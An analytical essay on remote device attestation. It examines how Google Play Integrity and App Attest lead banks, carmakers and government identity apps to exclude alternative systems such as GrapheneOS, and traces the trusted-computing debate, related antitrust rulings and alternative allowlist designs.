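A bank that tightens its device checks to stop fraud also refuses some honest customers, including people who have chosen an unusual operating system and people with an old phone or none at all. How reasonable this is depends largely on whether the check measures a phone's security or just confirms that a particular company has approved it.

### GrapheneOS and Google's certification

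GrapheneOS strengthens Android's defences against attack and runs with the bootloader locked, but it can get only Play Integrity's basic label because it is not certified Android. It has no licence for Google Mobile Services, the package of Google's apps and background software. Manufacturers need this licence to sell phones with official support for Google Play, as WinFuture's *Sicheres Android* (2026) explains.

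GrapheneOS argues that apps refuse its system only because of the missing licence, and that these apps are "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security". Google's rules support much of this argument, since the device tier admits certified phones that have missed years of security updates. GrapheneOS adds that Play Integrity passes some low-quality phones with broken hardware attestation, even though Google's certification requires working attestation. If so, Google makes an exception for faulty certified phones that it does not make for sound phones running a different system.

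The claim that there is no other reason goes too far. A bank knows from certification that a phone model passed Google's tests and that an identifiable manufacturer under contract to Google is responsible for the phone's software, though that manufacturer may neglect updates.

### Why a bank might refuse other systems

Android Developers presents Play Integrity as protection against abuse that can threaten an app's revenue, growth and user trust. Waag, a Dutch research institute that opposes using the service in public identity wallets, accepts that it can help reduce bots, banking fraud and cheating in games. These are good reasons to check phones, but they do not explain why every system without Google's certification should fail.

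GrapheneOS makes it easy for a bank to keep track of its boot keys. It publishes them in a signed file that a server can download automatically, and the file includes only phones that still receive proper updates for their drivers and firmware. The bank could also keep Play Integrity for everyone and read the hardware certificate only when a phone fails that check, so its other customers would notice no change. But it would still have to decide whether to trust the GrapheneOS developers. If it did this for one project, others would ask for the same, and the bank could argue that it cannot assess every alternative operating system.

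Support also costs money, because the bank would have to test new versions of its app on GrapheneOS and train staff, perhaps for a few thousand customers. The bank could avoid most of this cost by letting the app run without promising support, although some customers would still call when something broke.

Liability gives the bank's managers another reason to be cautious, one that has little to do with which phone is safer. If a thief empties an account through a phone that Google approved, the managers can tell an auditor that they followed common practice. Had they added the operating system to an allowlist themselves, they would have to defend that decision.

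A bank might also worry that a scammer will persuade a customer to install an altered version of Android, but the scammer would have to talk the customer through unlocking the bootloader and erasing the phone. Persuading someone to transfer money is usually much easier. The bank could detect the altered system by checking the phone's boot key against an allowlist. The risk therefore justifies refusing unlocked phones and unknown keys, but not refusing GrapheneOS.

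A better argument for Play Integrity is that Google supplies information missing from the hardware certificate. If criminals stole a bank's app-signing key, they could produce an altered copy of the app with a genuine signature. The hardware certificate would not reveal this, but Google's licence verdict could show that the copy did not come from Google Play. Google's device recall also lets a bank recognise a phone, whereas Android's attestation keys are designed to prevent such recognition. Fraud prevention can therefore justify some preference for Play Integrity, contrary to GrapheneOS's claim, though a bank without Google's information could compensate by lowering payment limits.

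It is unclear how many banks refuse GrapheneOS. The project lists apps that do, and in a post quoted by Tsai it describes banks and government services as the main adopters of these checks. MacDonald and Herwig found Play Integrity in very few banking apps, so most small banks probably do not use it to exclude GrapheneOS. But a few large banks that do could affect far more customers than all the small ones combined.

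### Volkswagen's app

In June 2026, Volkswagen drivers who use GrapheneOS reported that they could no longer sign in to the company's app. Depending on the car, the app can lock and unlock the doors, find a parked vehicle and schedule charging, according to CyberInsider. These drivers had lost features after buying their cars, and GrapheneOS encouraged them to ask Volkswagen for compensation. Antipov (2026) reported on 30 June, in *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту*, that GrapheneOS also asked them to leave one-star reviews on Google Play.

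Volkswagen had not commented publicly by then, but it later confirmed the restriction to heise online. Holwerda's *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application* quotes heise's report that the company had changed the app's servers to admit only Android devices with Google's Play Services preinstalled. The change also shut out LineageOS and /e/OS, two other Android-based alternatives. Volkswagen told heise that the affected drivers should not expect to regain access soon, but that it was looking into the matter.

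Its support staff explained in an email that the app "relies on security-relevant system components and certified Android standards" (quoted in Consumer Rights Wiki, *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems*, 2026).

The restriction may extend to other brands in the Volkswagen Group. In the forum thread *MyCupra App does not work anymore after update*, a user reported that the app for Cupra cars had stopped working on Sailfish OS, a Linux-based phone system that can run Android apps. Another user wrote that Huawei phones without Google's certification fail the same kind of check. The thread contains no statement from the company.

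Carmakers have good reason to want a secure phone for an app that can unlock a car, but Google's certification is a poor test of security. According to GrapheneOS, Hyundai and Kia used hardware attestation to recognise its system and added support for it several months before Volkswagen's change. Volkswagen could probably do the same, since the three companies' apps do a similar job. GrapheneOS gives no figures on whether the change affected theft or support costs.

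### The Swiss government's login

Switzerland's government login, AGOV, now supports GrapheneOS, which it used to refuse. On 13 July 2026 the Swiss lawyer Martin Steiger criticised the service for depending on Google and not supporting GrapheneOS. On 22 July AGOV (2026) announced that a compatible version of its app would follow at the end of the year. Steiger (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Behörden-Login AGOV unterstützt jetzt auch GrapheneOS*, that this version was available.

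AGOV explains its decision in an FAQ that Steiger quotes. AGOV describes GrapheneOS as an established version of Android that focuses on security and privacy. The GrapheneOS project publishes its security requirements for phones and how long each model will receive updates. AGOV can also use evidence from the phone's hardware to check that the official system is running unaltered. AGOV says this matters because people use the app to confirm that they are logging in to a public authority.

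A bank that says it cannot assess alternative systems could apply the same tests. GrapheneOS users would then gain access, but most users of other alternatives would remain shut out. LineageOS, for example, often runs with the bootloader unlocked, so the hardware cannot verify it.

GrapheneOS users download AGOV's app directly from the government, so they do not need Google Play. But they have to install security updates promptly themselves. AGOV publishes a hash of the file so they can check it for tampering.

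The Swiss Confederation also reconsidered its plan to offer the Android version of swiyu, its digital identity wallet, only through Google Play and to check it with Play Integrity.

### The EU's age-verification app

The EU is developing an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without giving a website their name or date of birth. An organisation called the issuer checks the person's age and sends the app a batch of signed proofs. The EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model* recommends batches of 30 proofs, each usable once and valid for up to three months. Without protection against copying, an adult could put the proofs on a child's phone or distribute them more widely.

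The dispute began in July 2025, when developers noticed that the project planned to verify devices with Play Integrity and App Attest. Sylvia van Os, who develops a loyalty-card app, objected that this would deepen Europe's dependence on American technology companies. Daniel Micay of GrapheneOS recommended Android's hardware attestation instead, according to heise online's *Too much Google*.

Scytales, the app's developer, replied that the checks would not depend on Google or Apple, Biometric Update reported. PPC Land quotes the project's documentation, which recommends following a general security standard for mobile apps and says compliance "should not be restricted to specific APIs from Google or Apple".

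In 2026 another user objected to tying the proofs to particular hardware. A maintainer answered that "hardware-bound attestation is a requirement of this project", but invited proposals for a different design, according to Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation*. The answer suggests a strict rule, but the project's documents are more flexible:

| Possible requirement | What the project's documents provide | Who is affected |
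|---|---|---|
| Keys in protected hardware | Required if the phone has such hardware | Phones without it can still use the app |
| A verdict from Google or Apple | Optional; one example of a suitable check | Alternative systems, if the organisation that deploys the app demands a verdict they cannot get |
| Detection of full administrative control | The deploying organisation has to add it | People who have taken such control of their phones |
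| An app on the European Commission's list | Required before an issuer sends any proofs | People who compile or modify the app themselves |

A Pixel running GrapheneOS has the same protected hardware as one running Google's system, so the EU's requirement does not by itself exclude it. A country could still exclude it by also requiring Play Integrity's device tier. The EU Age Verification Solution's *Production hardening guide* leaves such checks to whoever deploys the app.

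The developers decided that shutting out older phones would be worse than some risk of people copying proofs from them. They accepted that risk because the proofs expire quickly and protect only a yes-or-no answer about age. Allowing older phones weakens the case for a strict check on newer ones, because an adult who wants to copy proofs can use an old phone.

GrapheneOS rejects the hardware requirement. In a post quoted in a forum thread titled *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation*, it argues that hardware attestation "won't achieve anything" for age verification. That is an exaggeration, because keys in protected hardware make it harder to copy proofs in bulk. But they don't stop an adult from approving a check for a child in the same room. The threat model rates the remaining risk as medium and concludes that no remote check can prevent such approvals.

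The app aims for the assurance level "substantial", the middle of the EU's three levels for electronic identification. On 29 April 2026 the Commission adopted Recommendation 2026/1035, which establishes a common scheme with one list of trusted issuers and another of approved apps. Its detailed rules are still under development. The Commission also urged member states to make the app available by the end of 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids. EU recommendations are not legally binding, so each country can decide how strictly to follow this one.

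### Identity wallets

An identity wallet holds official identity data, so a thief who takes control of one can do more damage than someone with a stolen proof of age. EU law requires national wallets to meet assurance level "high". The rules also call for a vulnerability assessment every two years, according to Cryptomathic, which sells security software.

The EU publishes an example wallet that countries can use as a basis for their own. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, users asked its developers in February 2025 to remove the Play Integrity check. They reported that it excluded GrapheneOS, LineageOS, phones with unlocked bootloaders and some older devices.

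Germany's interior ministry has published detailed reasons for checking phones. The wallet asks for a PIN, but an attacker may be able to bypass it by exploiting a flaw in the operating system or the app. The ministry's *MDVM Concept* explains that phones generally lack an independent certificate showing how well their operating system and key storage resist attack, so the ministry plans to monitor known vulnerabilities in the phones people use.

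This is a better test than certification alone because it relates to actual flaws. If the ministry applied it evenly, a fully updated GrapheneOS phone should do well and a neglected certified phone should do badly.

It is less clear whether the German wallet will also need Google's approval. The ministry's published guidance requires Play Integrity's strong tier on newer phones. *Question regarding Android App Attestation*, a query to the developers, quotes the ministry's documentation as stating that the service "cannot be used without Google Play services". The person who posted it asked why key attestation was not enough. But in *EUDI Wallet & Linux Phones*, a talk from May 2026, Wildenhain described key attestation as the main check on Android and Play Integrity as an optional addition that the ministry might drop. Even if it did, GrapheneOS users would need the ministry's server to accept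 their boot keys.

Hochschule Bochum (2026), which hosted Wildenhain's talk, lists 20 November 2026 as the wallet's planned launch date, for Android and iPhones only. People don't need an account with the wallet, d-you, but they do need an Apple or Google account to install it from the official app stores. The government is looking into other ways to distribute it, according to d-you's *Frequently asked questions*. Because copies from outside Google Play cannot get the strong label, the government may have to relax its device check for them.

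Using the wallet is voluntary, and people can keep their physical documents. This greatly limits the harm to anyone it excludes, as long as public offices and companies continue to accept the alternatives.

### Desktop computers, old phones and self-compiled apps

Desktop Linux users can complete a website's EU age check by scanning a QR code on the site with a supported phone. The project has no version of the app for desktop Linux, so a person without such a phone cannot complete the check, and better support for alternative phone systems would not help them.

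Germany considered a design that depends less on phone apps. Its innovation agency SPRIND ran a 15-month competition for wallet prototypes, which ended in October 2025. Three of the four finalists built phone apps, and the fourth, wwWallet, ran in a browser. The ministry chose the phone-app approach.

Older phones can also fail the strong tier's requirement for a security update within the past year, often because the manufacturer has stopped providing updates. To get fixes, the owner may then have to buy a new phone or install an alternative operating system, but the alternative operating system would also fail the check.

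The German wallet can also keep a person's keys in secure hardware on a remote server, according to Wildenhain. This could help people whose phones have weak key storage, though their operating systems would still have to pass the other checks.

People who compile their own apps face another obstacle. The source code of the EU's age app is public, so anyone can build a working copy. But issuers are supposed to send proofs only to apps on the Commission's list. Someone who fixes a bug or removes an unwanted feature would therefore have an app that runs but cannot obtain a proof.

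The restriction is meant to keep out unsafe copies of the app. The official app asks for a PIN or fingerprint before it presents each proof, and an altered copy could skip that step or store its keys where anyone could copy them. The issuer cannot easily tell such a copy from one with a harmless change, so it refuses both. Experts can still check the public source code for flaws and privacy problems, but people cannot in practice change the app they use.

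### How many people a small percentage is

There is no reliable public count of the people these checks exclude. GrapheneOS has so far run only on Google's Pixel phones, which limits its number of users. That may change in 2027, when Motorola plans to offer its Signature 27 with GrapheneOS preinstalled, according to WinFuture.

Volkswagen has not published how many drivers it excludes either. AppGoblin's *Volkswagen* estimates that the Android app has 3.1 million installations but only about 159,200 monthly users. The installation figure probably includes many people who no longer use the app, so the monthly figure is a better guide to how many might notice a refusal.

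The following table shows how many people would fail a check at three possible rates. The middle rate is Google's estimate of the device-tier results lost in the 2025 change, used only as an example because it is not a count of people.

| Service | Users | 0.1% fail | 0.4% fail | 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's Android app, estimated monthly users | 159,200 | 160 | 640 | 1,600 |
| A large bank | 10 million | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
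| A national identity wallet | 50 million | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

A carmaker may see little reason to do extra work for a few hundred drivers. A government has more reason to, because even the lowest rate would exclude 50,000 people from a national wallet, and they cannot choose another government.

The share of honest people among those refused also matters. Suppose that 40,000 honest customers, out of the bank's 10 million, have phones that fail the check, and so do 2,000 fraudsters who would each steal 2,000 euros. If the bank refuses all 42,000, about 95% of the people it turns away are honest. It prevents at most 4 million euros in theft, and less if some fraudsters switch to approved phones.

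The saving works out at 100 euros for each honest customer refused. The bank could lose money overall if those customers left and each was worth more than that. Many would probably stay and buy a second phone for banking. If all 40,000 bought one for 100 euros, they would spend 4 million euros, as much as the bank had saved.

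## Control of the computer and the power of platform vendors

A customer who buys a second phone for banking still controls the first one and can install any software on it, but the bank's server rejects that phone. Critics worried about Microsoft and the Windows PC predicted this kind of pressure more than twenty years ago.

### Palladium and the trusted PC

Microsoft revealed a security project called Palladium in late June 2002, according to Lettice (2002), in *MS Palladium protects IT vendors, not you*. It was to build on an early version of the TPM, which Microsoft was developing with Intel, IBM, HP and AMD. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, a paper for EFF, describes the four main features of the plan:

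- **Memory curtaining** stops programs, and even the operating system, from reading another program's protected memory.
- **Secure input and output** stops other software from recording what a person types or sees.
- **Sealed storage** ties an encryption key to one program on one machine, so a virus that copies a private diary cannot decrypt it.
- **Remote attestation** lets other computers check which software the machine is running.

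Schoen thought all four could improve security and corrected several rumours about them. He said the new PCs would still run old programs, the hardware would not be specific to Windows, and neither Microsoft's design nor the chip would by itself prevent anyone from using a particular operating system. His main objection was to attestation, because it treats an owner's deliberate change to a program the same way as a virus's secret one.

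Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, was more hostile. In *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that the project would mainly serve software companies and the owners of films and music. He thought Microsoft would gain most from office software. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install a rival program, train its staff and convert its files. If the firm held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need each client's permission to move them. According to the economic theory Anderson cites, a software company's value roughly equals the total cost to its customers of switching to a competitor, so Microsoft would profit from making it harder to leave.

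The Free Software Foundation calls trusted computing "treacherous computing". Free software licences allow anyone to change a program and share the result. Anderson pointed out that people would keep this right under trusted computing, but a changed program would lose its certificate. Other trusted programs might then refuse to work with it. People who compile their own copy of the EU's age-verification app now face much the same problem.

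Microsoft never released Palladium in its full form, but the argument about attestation did not depend on it.

### From checking software to controlling it

The critics' case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A service can get reliable evidence of what software a device is running, and the owner cannot falsify it.
2. The service can refuse any device whose software it has not approved.
3. Some services will do this for reasons that do not benefit the owner.
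4. Owners need some of these services too much to give them up.
5. Therefore owners will in practice have to run approved software, even if their devices can run anything.

Before attestation, users could get around a service's software requirements by using software that imitated the required product. Schoen notes that when some online banks claimed in 2003 to require Microsoft's browser, customers set their own browsers to impersonate it. People did the same when Microsoft's MSN website briefly blocked other browsers. Samba, a free program that can replace a Windows file server, works because its developers studied how Windows computers communicate and imitated it. If Windows computers had required an attestation from the server, Microsoft could have shut Samba out permanently.

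Schoen therefore thought that a computer's owner benefits when other people cannot be sure what software it runs. The law is a poor substitute for that uncertainty. European law lets companies study a competitor's product to make a compatible one, but Anderson observed that this is only a right to try. A developer who lacks a key sealed in hardware will fail even with a strong legal position.

In *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), a talk published by Boing Boing, Cory Doctorow warns of a danger to the general-purpose computer, a machine that can run any program someone writes for it. He does not object to all security chips, and describes two ways to build a TPM. In one, the chip comes with a list of trusted keys, and the machine starts only software signed with those keys. In the other, which he is happy to have, the owner chooses the keys and the chip reports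 whether the software matches.

A Pixel running GrapheneOS comes close to that second kind, but a bank can still refuse it. So letting owners choose keys protects their control inside the device but doesn't remove the outside pressure that Schoen described.

Schoen's remedy was owner override, which would let owners decide what their attestations report. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* predicted that this would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies behind the TPM had so far resisted the idea.

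Some critics, such as the blogger lumi, go further and reject all remote attestation, including systems that would replace Google's judgement with someone else's. In *Remote Attestation Should Not Be Tolerated*, lumi argues that owners should have full control of every program on their devices. By that standard, a bank could not keep its own allowlist of operating systems, even one that included GrapheneOS.

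### Three replies

Defenders of trusted computing answered early on that attestation is voluntary, since an owner can run any system and decline to send an attestation, or turn the chip off. This is true of a PC or a Pixel, but not of an iPhone, whose owner cannot replace iOS. The critics already accept that the device can run anything, so the answer does not defeat their argument. Schoen replied that people will face enormous pressure to send an attestation once important services request one. That pressure depends on how many services do so, which gives the defenders' answer some force wherever people have good alternatives.

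Another defence of attestation is that a service may choose its customers. A bank risks money when it accepts a payment order, so it has a legitimate interest in the phone that sent it. Lumi's principle gives owners authority over programs on their own devices, but it does not establish that a bank's server must answer every program that contacts it. This is the strongest argument for attestation, and it holds up well when each bank decides for itself.

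A customer whose bank refuses their operating system can try another bank, but this works less well when all the banks rely on one company. If ten banks each have a one-in-five chance of refusing a particular operating system and decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in ten million. If all ten require the same label from Google, the chance is one in five. Real banks copy each other, so the first figure is too low, but a shared verdict still removes most of the customer's chance of finding a bank that accepts the system. Anderson made a similar point in 2003, comparing a single point of control to making everyone use the same bank.

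The third reply is that most people are safer on locked devices. According to daily.dev, Google says malware is 90 times more common in sideloaded apps, which are installed from outside an app store, than in apps on Google Play. The figure is Google's own and compares apps, so it does not show that alternative operating systems are less safe. A phone can also block harmful software without reporting anything to a bank. This reply therefore supports default locks more than attestation.

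A service that checks phones remotely can keep people on a safe configuration even when a scammer is urging them to change it. Schoen acknowledged that owner override would make this protection difficult to enforce.

### How the premises have held up

Events since 2002 strongly support the first two premises. An ordinary owner cannot make a Pixel's hardware attest that GrapheneOS is the manufacturer's system, and Volkswagen and Electronic Arts have refused users because of their operating systems. Criminals can sometimes bypass the check with a leaked key, so attestation may restrict a law-abiding owner more than it restricts a determined thief.

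Support for the third premise is mixed. Media services use attestation to protect films and music, as both authors expected. Services that refuse an updated GrapheneOS phone but accept an outdated certified one do not help the owner they refuse, but their motive may be to save effort or avoid blame. There is much less evidence that companies use attestation to shut out a rival's software, as Schoen feared would happen to Samba.

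The fourth premise is true only for some services. Anderson worried that within ten years Mac and Linux users might find it inconvenient to shop online, and that by 2008 the consequences of turning trusted computing off might be intolerable. Neither happened. Websites could not require attestation, and Google withdrew Web Environment Integrity, its proposal to provide it. Anderson also warned that courts and dictators could delete documents through the chip, but this has not become normal practice. Even among Android apps with at least a million downloads, MacDonald and Herwig found Play Integrity in fewer than one in ten.

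The conclusion therefore holds for people who depend on a bank, car app or public service that does not accept their system, but not for computing in general. Phones are much closer than PCs to what the critics described, partly because of the contracts behind phones.

### Google's contracts with phone makers

Anyone can turn Android's public source code into a new operating system, called a fork, but manufacturers need a licence for the Play Store and Google's other apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) describes three kinds of contract that Google used:

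- **Distribution agreements** required manufacturers to install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store.
- **Anti-fragmentation agreements** prohibited manufacturers that wanted Google's apps from selling any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- **Revenue share agreements** gave manufacturers and mobile networks part of Google's advertising income if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

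The anti-fragmentation agreements also covered devices without Google's apps, so a manufacturer that had signed one could not sell even a single model that ran an incompatible fork of Android. When Amazon sought manufacturers for devices running its fork, Fire OS, six of the largest refused and told Amazon they were worried about breaching their agreements. Google blamed Fire OS's failure on other factors, including its lack of the Play Store. The EU's General Court, which heard the case first, accepted that there could be other reasons for the failure but noted that those reasons also depended on Google's commercial policy.

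Forks also had a technical disadvantage. Many Android apps call proprietary Google functions that are missing from the public code, and the gap between Google's functions and the public code grew throughout the period the court examined. Without those functions, apps did not work properly and developers had to pay to fix them.

Play Integrity adds a harder version of this problem. The developers of a fork can try to write a substitute for Google's maps if an app needs them, but they cannot do the same for Google's device label, because only Google can issue a valid one.

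If a bank requires the device label, its customers need certified phones, and a manufacturer that wants those customers needs certification and a licence from Google. That licence has included terms about search and browsers that have nothing to do with the bank's security. The court examined contracts from before the Commission's 2018 decision, and Google's current terms may differ, but the manufacturer still needs Google's approval.

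EFF believes that Google has been raising technical barriers to match its contractual ones. The effects of the two overlap, but the evidence of intent concerns the contracts. Google's internal documents showed that it designed the anti-fragmentation terms partly to deprive incompatible forks of a market. The court did not consider whether Google had the same aim for Play Integrity.

### What Apple controls

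Apple does not need such contracts because it makes the phone, its operating system and the service that attests to both. No other manufacturer can build an iPhone with a modified iOS. iPhone owners have never had a choice of operating system, so App Attest rarely blocks anyone for using a different one.

A bank that disagrees with Google's verdict can read an Android phone's hardware certificate itself, but it cannot admit a device that Apple has rejected. People who want more control can buy a phone from another company, but this helps less if their bank accepts only verdicts from Apple and Google.

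Mac owners who turn off system protections may now lose access to apps that use App Attest, the same pressure Schoen predicted for the PC.

### What courts and regulators have decided

Four recent cases are relevant to Google's power over Android, but they mainly concern contracts, payments and access for rivals:

| Case | Conduct at issue | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Android agreements | Required installation of Search and Chrome; restrictions on forks | Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026 and confirmed a fine of 4.125 billion euros |
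| South Korea, Android agreements | Restrictions on forks | Seoul High Court ruled against Google in January 2024; Google appealed to the Supreme Court |
| South Korea, game releases | Promotion for games that launched only, or first, on Google Play | Seoul High Court upheld the violation in September 2026 but cancelled the fine of 42.1 billion won |
| EU, Digital Markets Act | Access for rival AI assistants and search engines | Commission issued two binding decisions on 16 July 2026, without fines |

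The first EU case began with a complaint in March 2013. The Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros in 2018. In 2022 the General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026). The final judgment came more than thirteen years after the complaint. Anderson had warned in 2003 that competition law might act only after people had become dependent on the technology.

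The Commission objected to Google preventing manufacturers of devices that carry its apps from selling other devices with incompatible forks. It did not dispute Google's right to set compatibility requirements for the devices that carry its apps. The judgment on forks therefore doesn't require Google to certify GrapheneOS or give it a device label.

Google argued that the agreements prevented Android from splitting into incompatible versions and protected its reputation. The General Court answered that manufacturers could keep phones with Google's apps compatible while using Android forks on other phones. It also found that Google had not shown why trademark rules, such as reserving the name "Android" for approved devices, would be inadequate. The Court of Justice rejected this part of the appeal as inadmissible without reconsidering those facts, because appeals are limited to points of law.

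A complainant challenging Play Integrity could borrow some of this reasoning and argue that recognising trusted boot keys would protect banks without excluding every alternative system. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the judgment to make abuse easier to prove. But Google could reply that it only supplies a verdict and that banks decide whom to refuse. It could also point to real security benefits, although that defence would be weaker because the device tier accepts phones without recent updates.

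The Korean regulator's 2021 decision concerned similar agreements, which Google had made a condition of licences for the Play Store and of early access to new Android versions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Law, Suspension of Fair Trade Commission's Corrective Order Effect on Google*. Google responded that the regulator had ignored the benefits of compatibility, Reuters reported. The fine rose from 207.4 to 224.9 billion won after the regulator calculated it in full. The regulator excluded the operating system market from the calculation because Google licenses Android for free (Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Raises Fine on Google for 'OS Gapjil'*). Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) lists Google's Supreme Court appeal as pending.

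In the games case, the court agreed that Google had broken the law but found that the regulator had counted too much revenue when setting the fine (Lee, 2026, *Google wins partial victory as South Korean court annuls Play Store fine*).

The July 2026 decisions under the Digital Markets Act require Google to let people choose a rival AI assistant, wake it by voice and have it act inside apps, according to Stan (2026), in *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*. Google must also share some search data with competitors. The Act, which sets rules for very large platforms, allows them to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of their operating systems if they can justify them. That exception concerns what Google may demand of rivals seeking access and does not address how banks use device verdicts.

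An assistant that acts inside a banking app may need permission to read or control the screen, which Play Integrity can report as a risk. If banks refused phones flagged this way, rival assistants could lose some of the access that the Commission ordered.

Complaints about Play Integrity have so far mostly been public criticism from groups such as GrapheneOS and EFF. EFF also cites three US antitrust cases that Google lost, over search, apps and advertising, but none was about attestation. A case on attestation would face the difficulty that a company can easily present an anti-competitive rule as a security measure, as Stanford CIS (2003) pointed out. The post considered a legal ban on misusing information about a computer's software as an alternative to owner override, but did not settle on either.

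### Android developer verification

Google is also introducing developer verification, which limits the apps people can easily install. Developers identify themselves to Google and register their apps, and the phone checks for that registration before installing an app. This is separate from attestation because the phone applies the check itself and does not have to prove anything to a bank.

Google's original timetable, from August 2025, required registration for every app that people installed on certified Android devices in four countries from September 2026. The first stage turned out narrower:

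| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Verification opened to all developers |
| June 2026 | Google began installing the service that checks registration on most Android devices |
| August 2026 | Accounts for hobbyists and a procedure for installing unregistered apps became available |
| 30 September 2026 | Checks began for seven app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand |
| January 2027 | Worldwide expansion begins with the same seven stores, then extends to all installation sources over several months |

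The seven stores belong to Google, Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and vivo (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). The checks apply to certified devices with Android 7 or later, so Google is changing the rules on phones people bought years ago.

People can still install unregistered apps in two ways. They can connect the phone to a computer and use Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, or they can use what Google calls the advanced flow. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists its steps:

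1. Open the phone's developer options and allow apps from unverified developers.
2. Unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is applying pressure to make the change.
3. Restart the phone and wait 24 hours.
4. Return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The delay makes sense against a scammer who keeps a victim on the phone and dictates each step, since few calls last a day. An experienced owner who chooses the indefinite option waits one day, which is a much smaller burden than a ban or losing access to a bank.

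Developers have more to lose. Students and hobbyists can avoid the fee and the identity document only if they distribute their apps to at most 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. Someone who writes an app for 60 activists and wants to stay anonymous would have to ask at least ten of them to install it through the advanced flow or from a computer.

Google says registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Because a few popular apps account for so many installs, the remaining installs could come from many small apps. The figure also doesn't measure safety. A verified developer can still publish malware, but Google can then block that developer's other apps, and the criminal needs a new identity to start again. Results from the first four countries will make it easier to judge whether this reduces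 fraud.

Owners of GrapheneOS phones are exempt because their phones are not certified, which is also why some apps refuse to run on them.

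## Designs that leave owners more control

Services can fight fraud without leaving Google and Apple to decide which operating systems people may use. Some alternatives keep attestation but let someone else approve the software, while others check a key or a person instead of the software. They differ in what abuse they can stop, whom they exclude and who sets the rules.

### Adding trusted systems to the allowlist

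A bank can keep its attestation check and accept more boot keys. Swissquote, a Swiss online bank, now does this for GrapheneOS in its main app, according to *Swissquote has launched official support for GrapheneOS for their main app*. A comment on LWN, a Linux news site, also names Yuh, another of the bank's apps.

The Swiss government has published a fuller set of conditions for swiyu, its identity wallet, after finding that it could trust an Android phone without Play Integrity. The Swiss Confederation's *swiyu wallet* (2025) lists what it would check instead:

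- The bootloader is locked, and the boot state is either Verified or SelfSigned with a trusted key.
- The operating system's version and patch level meet minimum requirements.
- The hardware attestation is valid, and nobody has revoked the keys behind it.
- The app has the government's signature.

These conditions exclude emulators and unlocked phones, but not phone farms. They should also exclude certified phones that have missed years of updates, which Play Integrity's device tier would accept.

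A dispute in the Netherlands shows why a payment company might still refuse. Wero is a European payment service due to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027. Users say that ASN Bank's app has intermittently blocked Wero payments on GrapheneOS since mid-October 2026, though they can still view their accounts. anoni.net's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) describes a letter to one user from Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative (EPI). EPI wrote that key attestation can prove that a key is in protected hardware, but cannot verify the app using the key or the running operating system. GrapheneOS claims in its developer guide that key attestation can verify both.

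Each account is incomplete. The certificate identifies the operating system that the phone started, but it cannot show later tampering, and it relies on that system to name the app. Play Integrity doesn't monitor the system continuously either. EPI's argument is stronger where it cites the extra signals that Google includes in its token, such as whether the app came from Google Play.

Other banks apparently do not require Google's approval of the phone. Users report that Wero payments work on GrapheneOS in the Triodos and N26 apps, though neither bank has confirmed this.

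Adding GrapheneOS's keys helps only people who run the official system on a supported Pixel. Retr0id and another commenter pointed out in a forum discussion that other alternative systems would still fail, as would GrapheneOS on different hardware or a copy that someone compiled and signed at home.

The bank decides which systems to trust, but Google keeps control of the hardware keys because the certificates lead back to Google's root. A bank could add another root to its server, and GrapheneOS has suggested creating one for its own devices. Many developers have not gone as far as the Swiss. Waag reports that the teams building the Dutch and Italian identity wallets have implemented Play Integrity.

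### UnifiedAttestation

A small bank may not want to assess operating systems itself. In March 2026, four companies that make Google-free phones and Android systems announced UnifiedAttestation, a shared service that would do it for them. They are Volla from Germany, iodé from France, Apostrophy from Switzerland, and Murena, which develops /e/OS. heise's *Paying without Google* describes three parts:

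- **An operating system service** lets an app ask whether the phone meets the security requirements.
- **A decentralised validation service** checks that the operating system has a valid certificate for that phone.
- **An open test suite** lets reviewers test and certify an operating system on a particular model.

The service builds on Android's hardware attestation, so it should detect the same altered systems as a bank's own allowlist if its reviewers are careful. The member companies plan to do the reviewing themselves, certifying each other's products. Volla's chief executive, Jörg Wurzer, argues that checks by competitors strengthen trust. Competitors have a reason to look for faults, but each also needs the others' approval for its own phones, so a small group may prefer not to be strict. An open test suite would help, because outsiders could repeat the tests. The group has also begun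 talks about moving the project to the Eclipse Foundation, a large European open-source organisation.

GrapheneOS refuses to take part in UnifiedAttestation. According to Johannsen (2026), in *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment*, the project thinks it would only replace Google with a European gatekeeper. GrapheneOS would prefer the EU to ban attestation. If banks and governments must check phones, it wants them to define the standards and certification to be free for even the smallest projects.

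GrapheneOS has also suggested that neutral organisations publish signed lists of trusted keys, which each bank could download and combine. A bank could then add a system missing from one list, which it can't do when a central service issues the verdict. The objection to UnifiedAttestation is strong as long as its members certify themselves. It would be weaker if banks ran the validation software with their own lists, which the planned open-source licence, Apache 2.0, should allow.

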